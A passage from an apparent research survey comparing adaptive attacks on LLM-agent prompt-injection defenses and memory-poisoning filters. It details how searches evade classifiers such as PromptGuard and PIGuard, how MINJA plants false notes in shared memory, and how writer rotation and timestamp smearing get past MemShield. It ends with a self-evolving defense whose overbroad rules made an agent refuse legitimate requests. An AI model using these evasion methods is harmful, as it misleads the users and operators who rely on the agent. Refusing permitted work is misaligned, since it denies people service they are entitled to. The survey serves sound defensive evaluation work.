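Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve recent defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The designers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the paper also appears at USENIX Security 2026.

| Type | Defense | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
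| Prompting | Spotlighting | Special markers separate trusted text from the rest | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt sandwiching | The user's request appears again after the untrusted text | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | The developer adds an instruction optimized against known jailbreaks | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | The developer trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | The developer trains the model to resist injections | 100% |
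| Training | MetaSecAlign | The developer trains the model to resist injections | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI | A small classifier labels text safe or unsafe | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | As above | 94% |
| Filter | PIGuard | As above | 71% |
| Filter | Model Armor | Google's proprietary filter | 90% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | A model has to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text | over 80% |
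| Secret knowledge | MELON | The agent runs twice, once without the user's request | 95% |

These figures cannot be used to rank the defenses, because Nasr and colleagues evaluated each defense on the tests its designers had used. The results in the table for Spotlighting, sandwiching and the four filters come from Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office and travel tasks while some of the material it reads contains an attacker's instructions. The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the task that the attacker substituted for the user's.

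MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarize what it read. If the agent makes the same tool calls as in the first run, MELON attributes them to planted text rather than the user. Nasr and colleagues' search got past MELON 76% of the time with Llama 3.3 70B, even when the attacker knew nothing about the defense. When the attacker knew how MELON worked, it wrote instructions that applied only when the agent was not summarizing, and success rose to 95%.

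### How the attacks search

Each attack repeats four steps. The attacker proposes some texts, scores them by how the defended system responds, selects the most promising, and uses those to update the next proposals. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's search for γ also ran candidates against the defense, but they had a single number to raise or lower. A sentence has no such number, so Nasr and colleagues used four ways of finding better candidates:

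- Gradients. With full access to a model, a program can estimate which word changes make the attacker's preferred output more likely. The estimates are unreliable, because small changes in wording can have large, unpredictable effects, and the team used this method only against RPO.
- Reinforcement learning. A language model writes an attack, receives the reply and a score, and tries again, five times per session. Training then reinforces whatever scored well. The attacking model also receives the part of the paper that explains the defense.
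- Evolutionary search. A program keeps a pool of candidate texts. One language model writes new versions of the better ones, and another grades the results from 1 to 10. The program can query the target up to 800 times.
- People. More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes.

Automated attackers sometimes raised their score without achieving anything. Against StruQ, for example, the attacking model learned to repeat a phrase many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

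People and the evolutionary search could be compared in 29 scenarios. In each one, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The best single participant succeeded in 75%, so much of the advantage came from having many people try.

In the competition, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, 9.3% of submissions succeeded with no filter and 23.8% succeeded against PromptGuard. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Participants differed in skill and chose how often to submit, so these rates don't measure how much protection a filter gives.

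### The four filters

The filters matter most here because they do the same job as a lesson filter. Three of the four, all except Model Armor, are small classifiers trained on ordinary prompts and known attacks. The table gives results with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's standard text, and the last column counts queries up to the first success, excluding failed searches.

| Filter | User's tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Median queries needed |
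|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

Nasr and colleagues write that all four filters substantially reduce the agent's usefulness, but PromptGuard barely reduced it and stopped almost no attacks. PIGuard stopped the most attacks, but with it the agent completed about half as many of its users' tasks. A filter that stops many attacks may do so by rejecting a lot of text, including honest text.

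Many of the texts that got past the filters look harmless. They present the attacker's action as a routine step, such as a company procedure. Nasr and colleagues argue that a filter could not reject them without also rejecting more honest text. Baruch and colleagues similarly hid their malicious updates within the spread of honest ones.

The choice of model can also make a filter look better than it is. GPT-5 Mini resisted AgentDojo's fixed attack in every scenario without any defense, so the 0% attack success rates with defenses added give no evidence about those defenses. The adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time against GPT-5 Mini both with no defense and with PromptGuard, but only 56% of the time with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard.

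### Fooling the agent and the detector together

Seven months earlier, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, had broken eight defenses, three of them detectors, with success rates above 50% for every one. They added a string of characters to each planted instruction and optimized it using full access to the parameters of both the agent's model and the detector. Against a detector, the attacker minimizes

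loss = α × (agent's resistance to the instruction) + (1 − α) × (detector's suspicion)

The formula has the same form as the backdoor loss from Baruch and colleagues, with the detector's injection score in place of the distance from the honest mean, and it worked just as well. Protect AI's detector flagged 61% of the original injections. After optimization, it flagged 1% of those aimed at an agent running on Vicuna-7B and 10% for an agent running on Llama3-8B.

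Two of the other defenses target the optimized strings. Perplexity filtering rejects text to which a language model assigns a very low probability. This usually includes the strings, since they tend to look like gibberish. Paraphrasing rewrites the text to try to destroy the string. Zhan and colleagues compared strings optimized without considering the defense with strings optimized to get past it.

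| Defense | Agent's model | String optimized with no defense in mind | String optimized against the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filtering | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filtering | Llama3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama3-8B | 8% | 54% |

Strings made for one defense usually worked best against that defense. Fang and colleagues had found the same pattern in attacks on Krum and the trimmed mean. A researcher who used a powerful optimizer without adapting it would have reported that paraphrasing stopped 92% of attacks on the Llama3 agent.

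Zhan and colleagues stress that their attacks succeeded more often than attacks with no defense in place, which succeeded 56% of the time against Vicuna and 9% against Llama3. But those baseline attacks did not use an optimized string, so the comparison does not show that the defenses were useless. Zhan and colleagues also did not measure how the defenses affected honest tasks.

### More tries or better tries?

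A weakness of Nasr and colleagues' comparison between fixed and adaptive attacks is that the adaptive attacker both learns from the replies and gets more chances. The fixed attack uses one standard text, while the adaptive search counts as a success if any of up to 800 queries works.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) separated the two. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios in which a language model does a job, such as reviewing a paper or answering support tickets, while another language model attacks it by controlling part of what it reads. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and remembers the earlier replies, while the defender starts afresh each round. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in a total of 945 battles. The table shows the share of battles that the attacker had won by each round.

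| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

An abstract by Jain and colleagues on the ICML website gives an earlier range of 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds. The attackers were still improving at round 15, when the researchers stopped to limit computation.

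In a separate experiment on three scenarios, one group of attackers kept its usual memory and another started from nothing on each of its 15 tries. The attackers with memory won 13 of 36 battles, and those without won none. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but 11 to 0 is still a clear difference. In these scenarios, extra tries helped little when the attacker could not learn from them.

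Recorded attacks also succeed much less often when reused. Jain and colleagues saved the texts from 62 successful battles and replayed them in order. The texts worked in 67% of trials against the model that had originally lost and in 12% against the other two models. A benchmark made of old attacks will therefore tend to overestimate the security of any model that the attackers did not practice on.

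Average rates can also hide large differences between scenarios, and an attacker who can choose the scenario will pick one where the defender is weak. Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall failure rate, but in a scenario about protecting an earlier user's password it failed in 38 of 60 battles against an Opus attacker, while GPT-5.4 failed in 14 and Gemini in 12. In a scenario where the attacker invents new review scores for a paper, Opus failed in none of its 60 battles and Gemini failed in 47.

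### What the attackers could see and spend

Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and knowledge of the defense, because they wanted to know whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break. In their tests of the filters, the attacker also received the filter's verdict and confidence score after every try, though an operator could withhold both.

Attackers with less access did worse but still succeeded. In the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, attackers had only 15 rounds, although they saw the defender's full replies and learned whether they had won. *Adaptive Attacks Expose Superficial Defenses and User-Underspecification Limits in LLM Agents* describes an attack that needs few resources and no access to the target model's internals. A language model keeps rewriting the injection. The attack succeeded in 28% of cases against a filter that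 had stopped every fixed attack.

A filter does make attacks harder. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 queries with no filter and 46 with PIGuard, and searches against PIGuard failed in 29% of scenarios. Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are worth having against unskilled or opportunistic attackers. But 46 queries is a small number. If a lesson store accepted five lessons a day from each account and its filter were as hard to pass as PIGuard, an attacker would need ten days with one account, or one day with ten.

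Even that delay applies only if the attacker has to practice on the real store. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are not proprietary, so an attacker can run them privately and submit only the text that passes, much as the attackers in federated learning ran Krum on their own computers.

Adding more filters may help, but there is little evidence on this. Nasr and colleagues state that their attacks also got past combinations of filters, but they give no separate figures for these. Zhan and colleagues did not test combinations.

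### Which defenses held best?

Some of the protection came from the model, since the search succeeded less often against every defense with GPT-5 Mini than with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defenses made no model more robust, but with GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting reduced the search's success from 75% to 47%. Single runs of the search vary a lot, so part of this drop may be luck. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini, but they did not test this.

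The software around the model also affects how often attacks succeed. Jain and colleagues ran a competition in which all teams used the same model, gpt-oss-20b, and wrote their own instructions and checks for it. Attackers won 29.6% of battles against the organizers' basic defender and 8.5% against one of the best teams' defenders. That team's defender also gave satisfactory answers to 97.8% of harmless questions on the first try, slightly more than the basic one. However, the harmless questions came from different scenarios, and the team may have changed its defender between the two tests.

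A single added paragraph, which told the defender to distrust later additions that contradict the main text, helped against some attacks. Across six scenarios, the attacker's wins fell from 110 of 270 battles to 70. In the scenario with the invented review scores, wins fell from 13 of 45 to none, but in the password scenario they stayed at 18 of 45. The attacker learned from the defender's replies and had not been asked to find a way around the paragraph.

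Memory helped the defender, as it helped the server in federated learning. The attacker won 31 of 54 battles against a defender that started afresh, but 17 of 54 against one that could remember the attacker's earlier attempts. Attackers instructed to account for the defender's memory won only 8, so those instructions were probably not a strong adaptation. Like the server, the defender must be able to recognize a returning attacker.

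The twelve defenses did not include the strongest candidates. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, describe systems that enforce a fixed policy outside the model, so that planted text cannot change which actions the policy permits. Several of these systems' designers report almost no successful attacks on AgentDojo. Nasr and colleagues point out that AgentDojo comes only with fixed attacks. However, they left out some defenses of this kind, such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because the attacks would have been bound to fail in most of their scenarios. They add that this approach suits only a limited range of tasks and noticeably reduces what the agent can do.

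Planning first works when the user has said what to do, but it gives less protection when the user leaves that decision to a document the agent has not yet read. On such tasks, the low-effort rewriting attack succeeded 64% of the time against the filter that had stopped every fixed attack, compared with 28% across all tasks. An agent that consults a lesson store to find out how to proceed is in the same position, because a lesson is useful only if it can change the plan.

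## How do today's memory filters work, and how were they tested?

The filters in the last section check text that an agent is about to read. Filtering memory is harder, because a stored entry may do nothing for weeks and then affect many tasks. Researchers have proposed several memory filters since 2025 and tested most of them on existing attacks or attacks they had fixed beforehand. The filters usually did much worse when the attacker knew how they worked.

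### Where a filter can act

*The Price of Safety* (2026) groups memory defenses by when they check an entry. Write-time defenses check it as it enters the store, read-time defenses when the system retrieves it, and act-time defenses just before it affects a decision.

The simplest filters check entries when they are written to memory, and *MemForm* (2026) describes three. A keyword filter searches each candidate entry for known injection phrases and unconditional commands, without using a language model. A judge is a language model that reads up to four candidates per call, considers each separately, and returns a decision, a confidence score and a short justification. A sanitizer applies fixed rules and then uses a model to decide whether to keep the entry, reject it or clean it up.

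A filter that runs at write time can examine the entry but not the tasks that will later retrieve it. A filter that runs at read time can use the task and compare the retrieved entries with each other, but it has to run again at every retrieval. *MEMSAD* (2026), a write-time detector of unusual entries, takes about 2 milliseconds per entry and adds no overhead to retrieval. That advantage is smaller in a lesson store, where agents write about as often as they read.

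### Scoring each entry for trust

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built a filter that gives each memory entry a trust score between 0 and 1. Their agent answers questions about patients by writing database code, and all the hospital's staff share its memory. The attack, MINJA, needs only an ordinary account. The attacker asks plausible questions that include a false note, such as that one patient's records are now under another patient's number, and the agent saves these exchanges. The attacker then repeats the question with shorter and shorter versions of the note until the stored entries look ordinary. When a colleague later asks about the first patient, the agent may retrieve these entries and look up the wrong person.

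The filter works in five steps:

1. A guard, which is a language model combined with fixed rules, checks the question for suspicious phrases and skips it if the risk looks high.
2. After the agent answers, the guard rates whether the code is safe, whether it is relevant to the question, and whether the answer matches the correct one. This produces the initial score.
3. The filter adjusts the score. It checks the answer against the dataset's labels, can rerun the code in isolation, and searches for dangerous code and known poisoning phrases.
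4. If the score is high enough, the system stores the entry.
5. At retrieval, the filter lowers the scores of older entries, drops any that fall below a threshold or match a known poisoning pattern, and ranks the rest by similarity and trust.

Steps 2 and 3 use the correct answers, which come with a benchmark but not with a working hospital system. In a hospital, the score would have to rely on weaker evidence.

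Sunil and colleagues tested the filter with 101 poisoned questions. They wrote the questions to look like meaningful clinical requests that might pass the guard, but did not revise them in response to the filter's scores. The filter failed in opposite ways in the two runs.

With GPT-4o-mini as both agent and guard, 23 entries reached the scoring stage, and the filter rejected all of them. Only two came from poisoned questions. Sunil and colleagues think the guard had probably stopped many of the other poisoned entries earlier. They acknowledge that the filter also rejected honest entries and kept the store safe only by leaving it empty.

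With Gemini 2.0 Flash, 151 entries reached the scoring stage. The filter accepted 82, all with a perfect score of 1.0, and 54 of these were poisoned. The paper does not report how many of the 69 rejected entries were poisoned. If each of the 101 poisoned questions produced one entry, the filter would have rejected 47 poisoned entries and 22 honest ones. It would then have accepted 53% of the poisoned entries and 56% of the honest ones, hardly better than chance.

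Step 5 could not fix this because lowering scores with age penalizes honest and poisoned entries equally. When Sunil and colleagues simulated retrieval with a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed none of the 82. The paper also does not explain why the 54 entries got past the guard, even though the marker word the researchers used to identify them is on the guard's list of suspicious phrases.

Their tests without a filter are more reassuring. On an empty memory, MINJA succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory already held six honest entries, two of them about the patient in question, success fell to 7% and 0%. The system retrieved the honest entries instead because they resembled later questions more closely. When it retrieved ten entries per question instead of three, success rose again to 38% and 27%. Testing on an empty memory therefore exaggerates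 the danger, much as tests on small federations did in federated learning. But an attacker can choose an unusual subject, on which a real memory may hold few entries.

### Letting related memories outvote a poisoned one

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, argue that a filter cannot reliably judge a memory entry in isolation. For example, advice to handle urgent-looking emails first may seem sensible, but it can lead an agent to act on a phishing email. Their filter therefore runs when the agent retrieves memories, and compares the actions the agent would take based on each one.

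For each task, the system retrieves four memories. For each memory, a language model explains how it would approach the task using that memory alone, then reduces the explanation to a chain of items and relations, which Wei and colleagues call a reasoning path. A judge model reads all four paths, writes a plan that reflects the most common or coherent reasoning, and compares each path with the plan. The filter discards any memory whose path is inconsistent with the plan.

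In the email example, three memories might lead the agent to check the sender first, while the poisoned one leads it straight to the urgent message. The judge's plan would include checking the sender, so the filter would drop the poisoned memory.

The filter also saves each rejected path in a separate store of past failures. Before the agent acts, the system turns the agent's plan into a path and searches the store for similar failures. If it finds any, the agent has to revise the plan.

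Wei and colleagues tested the filter against two existing attacks, AgentPoison and MINJA, and against misinformation in a group of cooperating agents. In AgentPoison, the attacker writes directly to the memory and designs entries that the system will retrieve when a question contains a chosen trigger. In the threat model, the attacker can know the format of the memory and, in a stronger version, work out how retrieval behaves, but does not know about the consensus check.

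The table shows the results against AgentPoison. Attack success means that the agent's final answer or action was the one the attacker wanted. Accuracy is the share of ordinary questions the agent answers correctly. DPR and REALM are two retrieval methods.

| Task | Model and retrieval method | Attack success without → with filter | Accuracy without → with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100% → 36% | 83% → 71% |
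| Health records | Llama 8B, DPR | 100% → 36% | 63% → 64% |
| Health records | GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100% → 13% | 77% → 75% |
| Health records | Llama 8B, REALM | 100% → 6% | 49% → 39% |
| General questions | GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 36% → 23% | 63% → 77% |
| General questions | Llama 8B, DPR | 48% → 43% | 52% → 66% |
| General questions | GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 28% → 18% | 71% → 77% |
| General questions | Llama 8B, REALM | 54% → 34% | 60% → 54% |

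*A-MemGuard* states in its abstract on the ICML conference site that the filter cuts attack success by over 95%, but none of the final results in the table shows a reduction that large. The figure fits an earlier stage of the attack on health records, where success at retrieval fell from 100% to about 2% or less. Final success remained higher, and Wei and colleagues do not explain the gap. In a separate test with eight retrieved memories instead of four, final attack success on health records fell to about 4%, which is closer to the claim. Against MINJA, the filter reduced success from about 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and to 23% with Llama.

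The health-record tests were small. Most of the attack success rates are multiples of 1/47, so there were probably 47 test cases, and the 6% in the table is three of them.

Wei and colleagues measured how the filter affected honest work by testing accuracy on ordinary questions, which fell in four of the eight settings and rose in the other four. They do not report how many honest memories the filter discarded, so its false rejection rate is unknown. The filter roughly doubled the text the model had to process, from 3,600 to 7,800 tokens (pieces of words).

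To explain why the consensus check works, they turned records of honest and malicious interactions into graphs of items and relations, and found that under 1% of the relations appeared in both. The low overlap may have little to do with malice, because a relation between a particular person and a particular file may not recur in any other record, honest or not. Comparing two sets of honest records would have shown how much overlap to expect.

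Like the median in federated learning, the check assumes an honest majority. Wei and colleagues assume that only a small fraction of the memory is malicious, but the vote is among four retrieved memories, so an attacker needs to control only three of them, however large the store. Retrieving eight memories helped in their tests, probably because the extra ones were honest, but a patient attacker could plant more malicious ones.

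An honest majority can also be wrong, as it was about reading lists page by page in the IBM experiment. If an agent had retrieved three lessons with that advice and one that corrected it, the consensus check would probably have rejected the correction and saved it as a failure.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) point out in *When Agents Remember Too Much* that the method also cannot work where the memory holds separate facts, such as a colleague's email address, because these produce no comparable reasoning paths. They propose combining a write-time policy with a read-time screen, and report that this greatly weakened their own attack, which hides false information in emails.

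### Checking who wrote the entries, and when

Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, assume the attack that the consensus check handles badly, in which several retrieved entries work together. Their filter first ignores the text and looks at the metadata, the record of who wrote each entry, when, and in what context, such as a session. It checks the four retrieved entries as a batch and computes three numbers:

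- temporal burst: the share of pairs of entries written within a short time of each other
- provenance overlap: 1 − (number of different writers) / (number of entries)
- context overlap: the largest share of entries with the same context tag

In an example from Deshmukh and colleagues, a batch has four entries. One account wrote three of them within seconds in the same session, and the fourth is old and legitimate. Three of the six possible pairs are close in time, so the burst is 0.5. There are two writers for four entries, so the provenance overlap is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Three entries share a tag, so the context overlap is 0.75. A formula fitted to examples combines these numbers into a score of 0.91, which is above the threshold of 0.78, so the filter flags the batch without calling a language model.

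If the score is below the threshold, a judge model reads each entry and gives a probability that it is malicious. The filter flags the batch if the highest probability exceeds a second threshold. To set this threshold, Deshmukh and colleagues ran the judge on 30 clean batches and applied a statistical method called split-conformal calibration. It guarantees that the judge will flag a new clean batch with a probability of at most

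α + 1/(N + 1) = 0.05 + 1/31 ≈ 0.082

where N is the number of calibration batches and α is a target the designer chooses. The guarantee holds only if future clean batches resemble the calibration batches.

Across four language models, three retrieval methods and four datasets, MemShield caught 99% of poisoned batches. The metadata check alone also caught 99%, so the judge added almost nothing against these attacks. The judge alone caught 38%, and none with Mistral-7B, where it gave even clean entries probabilities near 1 and the calibrated threshold rose to 1 as a result.

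That result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers defined a coordinated attack using the same three features that the filter measures. In their definition, at least two of the retrieved entries are poisoned, and the poisoned entries share writers, arrive in a burst and reuse a context tag.

The false positive rate, the share of clean batches that the filter flagged, averaged 9.6%, and the slides report that it was above 10% in 23 of the 48 combinations. In the workshop abstract for *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das describe the results as within the bound of 8.2%, but that bound covers only the judge. The metadata check has its own threshold, set so that about 5% of clean batches exceed it, so the two stages together could flag up to about 13%. The abstract also counts 12 attacks, whereas the slides list two.

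It could be much higher in a lesson store, where one task can produce several lessons. If an agent retrieved three lessons from the same task and one other lesson, the batch would have the same metadata as the attack in the example, with one writer, one session and a few seconds between entries. MemShield would score the batch 0.91 and flag it, even though all four lessons were honest.

### Attacks designed against MemShield

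Unlike the designers of the other two filters, Deshmukh and colleagues also designed attacks to get past their own filter, a metadata check. There are three. In writer rotation, the attacker uses a different account for each entry. In timestamp smearing, the attacker spreads the entries out over time. In triple evasion, the attacker does both and also varies the context tag.

| Attack | Poisoned batches caught |
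|---|---|
| The two original attacks | 99% |
| Timestamp smearing | 87% |
| Writer rotation | 73% |
| Triple evasion | 47% |

The 47% is close to the 38% that the judge caught alone, as expected once the metadata no longer reveals which entries are malicious. The attacks still followed fixed recipes, and nobody searched for entries that would also fool the judge, so the filter may catch less than 47% of a determined attacker's entries.

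Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that detection holds up as long as two of the three signals remain. They also argue that removing all three turns the attack into a single-entry attack, which they treat as out of scope because there is no relationship between entries to detect. However, the three poisoned entries would still be there and support each other, even though the metadata would no longer link them.

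Triple evasion would also take the attacker little effort. The filter's time window can be as long as six hours, so three accounts that each write one entry in a separate session could finish in just over 12 hours. The abstract describes an attacker who controls a few user accounts. If a lesson store has open sign-up, an attacker can create as many accounts as it wants, like the fake clients in federated learning.

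Even without evasion, MemShield caught a smaller share of batches when they contained fewer poisoned entries. It caught 73% of batches with two poisoned entries, 93% with three and all with four.

### Checking before the agent acts

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) places the check at the last stage and uses an entry's origin to determine what it may authorize, so the filter does not have to decide whether the text looks malicious. The check is a fixed rule that takes about 1.3 microseconds, compared with about two seconds for a judge model.

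The new check's designers tested five kinds of defense on eight models, using a direct attack and three forms of laundering. In laundering, an attacker hides a false claim's suspicious origin by getting the claim repeated or summarized, or by making it appear to have independent support. Laundered entries got past content-based trust scoring 68% of the time. When the attacker used summaries or repetition, they got past a defense that tracks the origin of entries 47% of the time. The new check stopped every attack and allowed all the legitimate actions in the test.

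These results cover a limited set of attacks and legitimate actions that the designers chose. An origin check is also hard to apply to a lesson store, which exists to let one agent's experience change what other agents do. If a lesson from an unknown agent could never authorize anything, many useful lessons would have no effect.

### The same attacks on every filter

Each of these filters faced a different set of attacks, so their results are not comparable. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested several kinds of defense on the same 1,227 cases. Each case contains an honest history, a poisoned addition and a later question that should bring out the harm. The researchers divided the cases into three levels:

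- L1: one entry that is openly harmful, such as a false address for a company's server
- L2: several entries that look harmless separately but together lead the agent to the false address
- L3: one entry that has no effect until a particular situation arises, such as the preparation of a monthly report

Their main metric is the behavioral corruption rate, the share of cases in which the agent's response matches what the attacker wanted. A poisoned entry that is stored but never changes an answer does not count toward this rate. Clean accuracy is the share of correct responses when no one has poisoned the memory.

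Without a defense, corruption rates for the ten models ranged from 55% for GPT-4o to 67% for GPT-5, and more capable models were not safer. The table gives averages for some of the defenses, including a version of Sunil and colleagues' trust-scored sanitization.

| Defense | Corrupted overall | L1 | L2 | L3 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 45% | 52% | 77% | 94% |
| Perplexity filter | 59% | 50% | 45% | 69% | 61% |
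| Ranking entries by the reliability of their source | 52% | 44% | 17% | 72% | 94% |
| PromptGuard | 28% | 13% | 30% | 35% | 93% |
| Trust-scored sanitization | 27% | 8% | 30% | 37% | 93% |
| Write-time consistency check | 20% | 5% | 23% | 28% | 94% |
| Model as judge at write time | 18% | 12% | 22% | 19% | 94% |
| Combination of three defenses | 11% | 4% | 12% | 14% | 94% |

Sanitization left the most corruption at L3, but L3 also had the most to begin with. Sanitization removed the smallest share at L2, where harm was split across several entries. It removed 42% of the corruption there, compared with about half at L3 and 82% at L1.

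Gao and colleagues also examined why attacks survived the write-time filters. They removed the poisoned entries from what the agent retrieved and checked whether its answer changed. At L2, the attack often failed at retrieval. In 39% of cases, the filters admitted the pieces but the system did not retrieve them all. When the agent received every piece, 84% of the attacks worked. An attacker could succeed more often by writing pieces that the same questions are likely to retrieve.

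To measure how far the pieces depend on each other, they used

interaction = (effect of removing A) + (effect of removing B) − (effect of removing both)

If an attack needs both A and B, removing either one or both stops it, so each effect is 1 and the interaction is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If A and B are copies, removing one changes nothing but removing both stops the attack, so the interaction is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The average at L2 was 0.18, so the entries tended to need each other. A filter that tests entries by removing them one at a time could find entries that need each other but would miss copies. Near-identical malicious clients probably escaped the repairs to Krum in this way.

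The tests used the same cases for every defense, so nobody adapted an attack to any of them. PromptGuard cut corruption by more than half here, but an adaptive search had beaten it 94% of the time on a prompt-injection benchmark. Those were different tasks, but no row of the table includes a result against an adaptive attacker.

Clean accuracy barely changed with most defenses, but it may not capture all the harm to honest users. In the clean runs, the agent answers from its honest history, which contains no change of the kind the poisoned entry makes. A company's server address sometimes changes, so a filter that rejected every such update would do very well on this benchmark but leave agents using outdated addresses.

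### Entries optimized for the memory system

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an attacker gains by optimizing its entries against the memory system, not against a filter. The benchmark has 155 task sequences. Early in a sequence, the agent reads one tool result to which the attacker has added text. The attacker does nothing more while the agent goes on to other tasks and updates its memory after each one.

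They use two metrics. Behavioral reach is the share of sequences in which the attacker gets the intended behavior in at least one later task. Task-level behavioral reach is the share of all later tasks in which this happens. If a sequence has ten later tasks and the attack works in two of them, the sequence counts fully toward behavioral reach but adds only two successes out of ten tasks to the task-level figure.

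For the optimized attack, a language model received a description of the memory system and proposed several texts. The researchers tried them on separate practice tasks, and the model revised them based on the results. The table gives results for agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna in sequences from a single domain, such as banking or travel.

| Memory system | Behavioral reach, unoptimized → optimized | Task-level reach, unoptimized → optimized |
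|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 46% → 71% | 21% → 44% |
| Graphiti | 25% → 30% | 8% → 9% |
| Letta | 17% → 51% | 15% → 46% |
| Mem0 | 15% → 40% | 8% → 21% |
| Memora | 39% → 67% | 20% → 30% |

Optimizing the text made the attack more effective against all five systems, by 2 to 31 percentage points at the task level. Letta would have ranked among the safer systems by behavioral reach in a test that used only the unoptimized text, but it had the highest task-level reach of the five with the optimized text. Its agents retrieved the unoptimized text in 65% of later tasks and acted on it in about a quarter of those. They retrieved the optimized text slightly more often, but acted on it 64% of the time.

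Graphiti resisted best, though not by refusing to store the poisoned text. In one banking sequence, it stored the text exactly, but its retrieval step returned only short facts that left it out. A memory system's design can therefore filter out poisoned text by accident. Mem0, which uses a language model to extract facts before storing anything, saved the unoptimized text in 61% of sequences and the optimized text in 77%.

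A fuller memory reduced the harm here too. When each agent started with about 50 earlier conversations, task-level reach was at most 5%, and zero for Letta. But the attack on Memora worked at least once in 45% of sequences, so the task-level rate alone doesn't show how many agents the attack eventually reached.

### Does evading a filter weaken the attack?

Designers sometimes defend a filter by arguing that an attacker can get past it only by weakening the attack. *MemIncept*, an attack paper, describes this tradeoff in earlier memory attacks, where entries that change the agent's behavior tend to look malicious and entries that look harmless tend to have less effect.

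The argument holds when the filter measures what causes the harm. Momentum in federated learning met this condition, because an attacker who made smaller shifts to stay hidden also did less damage. A memory filter meets it if the feature that gives a malicious entry away is also the feature that influences the agent.

Evading MemShield takes some time and a few accounts but need not weaken the attacker's entries. An agent follows advice because of what the text recommends, and the recommendation is the same whether the attacker uses one account or three.

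Classifiers that look for malicious wording have a similar problem. *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) describes an attack in which every planted entry has to read like legitimate company policy. AprielGuard, a classifier meant to catch such attacks, flagged none of them in 508 checks. According to the paper's project page (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), the memory system then stores the entry without any label showing where it came from, so it looks as trustworthy as the genuine ones. The agent later retrieves it, cites it as policy and produces output that it should not. Sounding official helps the entry get past the classifier and also gives the agent a reason to obey it. The 508 checks measured only evasion, so they do not show how much influence, if any, the entries lost by having to sound official.

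The argument applies better to the consensus check in A-MemGuard. To pass, a single poisoned memory has to lead to much the same reasoning as the honest ones, which leaves it little room to change the outcome. But this assumes that the system retrieves several honest memories on the subject and that they outnumber the poisoned ones. An attacker could choose a subject on which the store has almost nothing, or plant several entries that agree. *MemIncept* takes the second approach, generating sets of harmless-looking queries that together bias the agent, and presents this as a way out of the dilemma.

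### A defense that learned to refuse honest work

Some defenses write their own rules after each attack. Noor and Jiang (2026) studied one, Self-Evolving Defense (SED), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*. After each task, a judge model decides whether the agent did something harmful. If it did, another model writes a rule to prevent that behavior. The system stores this rule and retrieves it for later tasks. The rules are lessons in the sense used here, and the judge is the filter that decides which tasks the system may learn from.

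In SED's released test, the system used the benchmark's answer key to identify harmful tasks. Noor and Jiang replaced the answer key with SED's judge, because an operator would not have one. They then hid an instruction in material an agent was reading on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The agent obeyed the instruction, which was to add an outsider to a private channel, and the judge correctly classified the result as harmful. But the rule SED wrote was often too broad. It treated adding people to channels as dangerous in general, when the problem was that the request came from untrusted text.

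Before the attack, an agent running on a Nemotron model completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people, over ten runs. After one poisoned task, it completed 18, and it refused at least one request in every run. The defense still blocked all 60 attempts at the original kind of attack, and unrelated tasks were unaffected. The attack raised the false rejection rate for these requests from 0% to 64%, which an operator who measured only the attack success rate would have missed.

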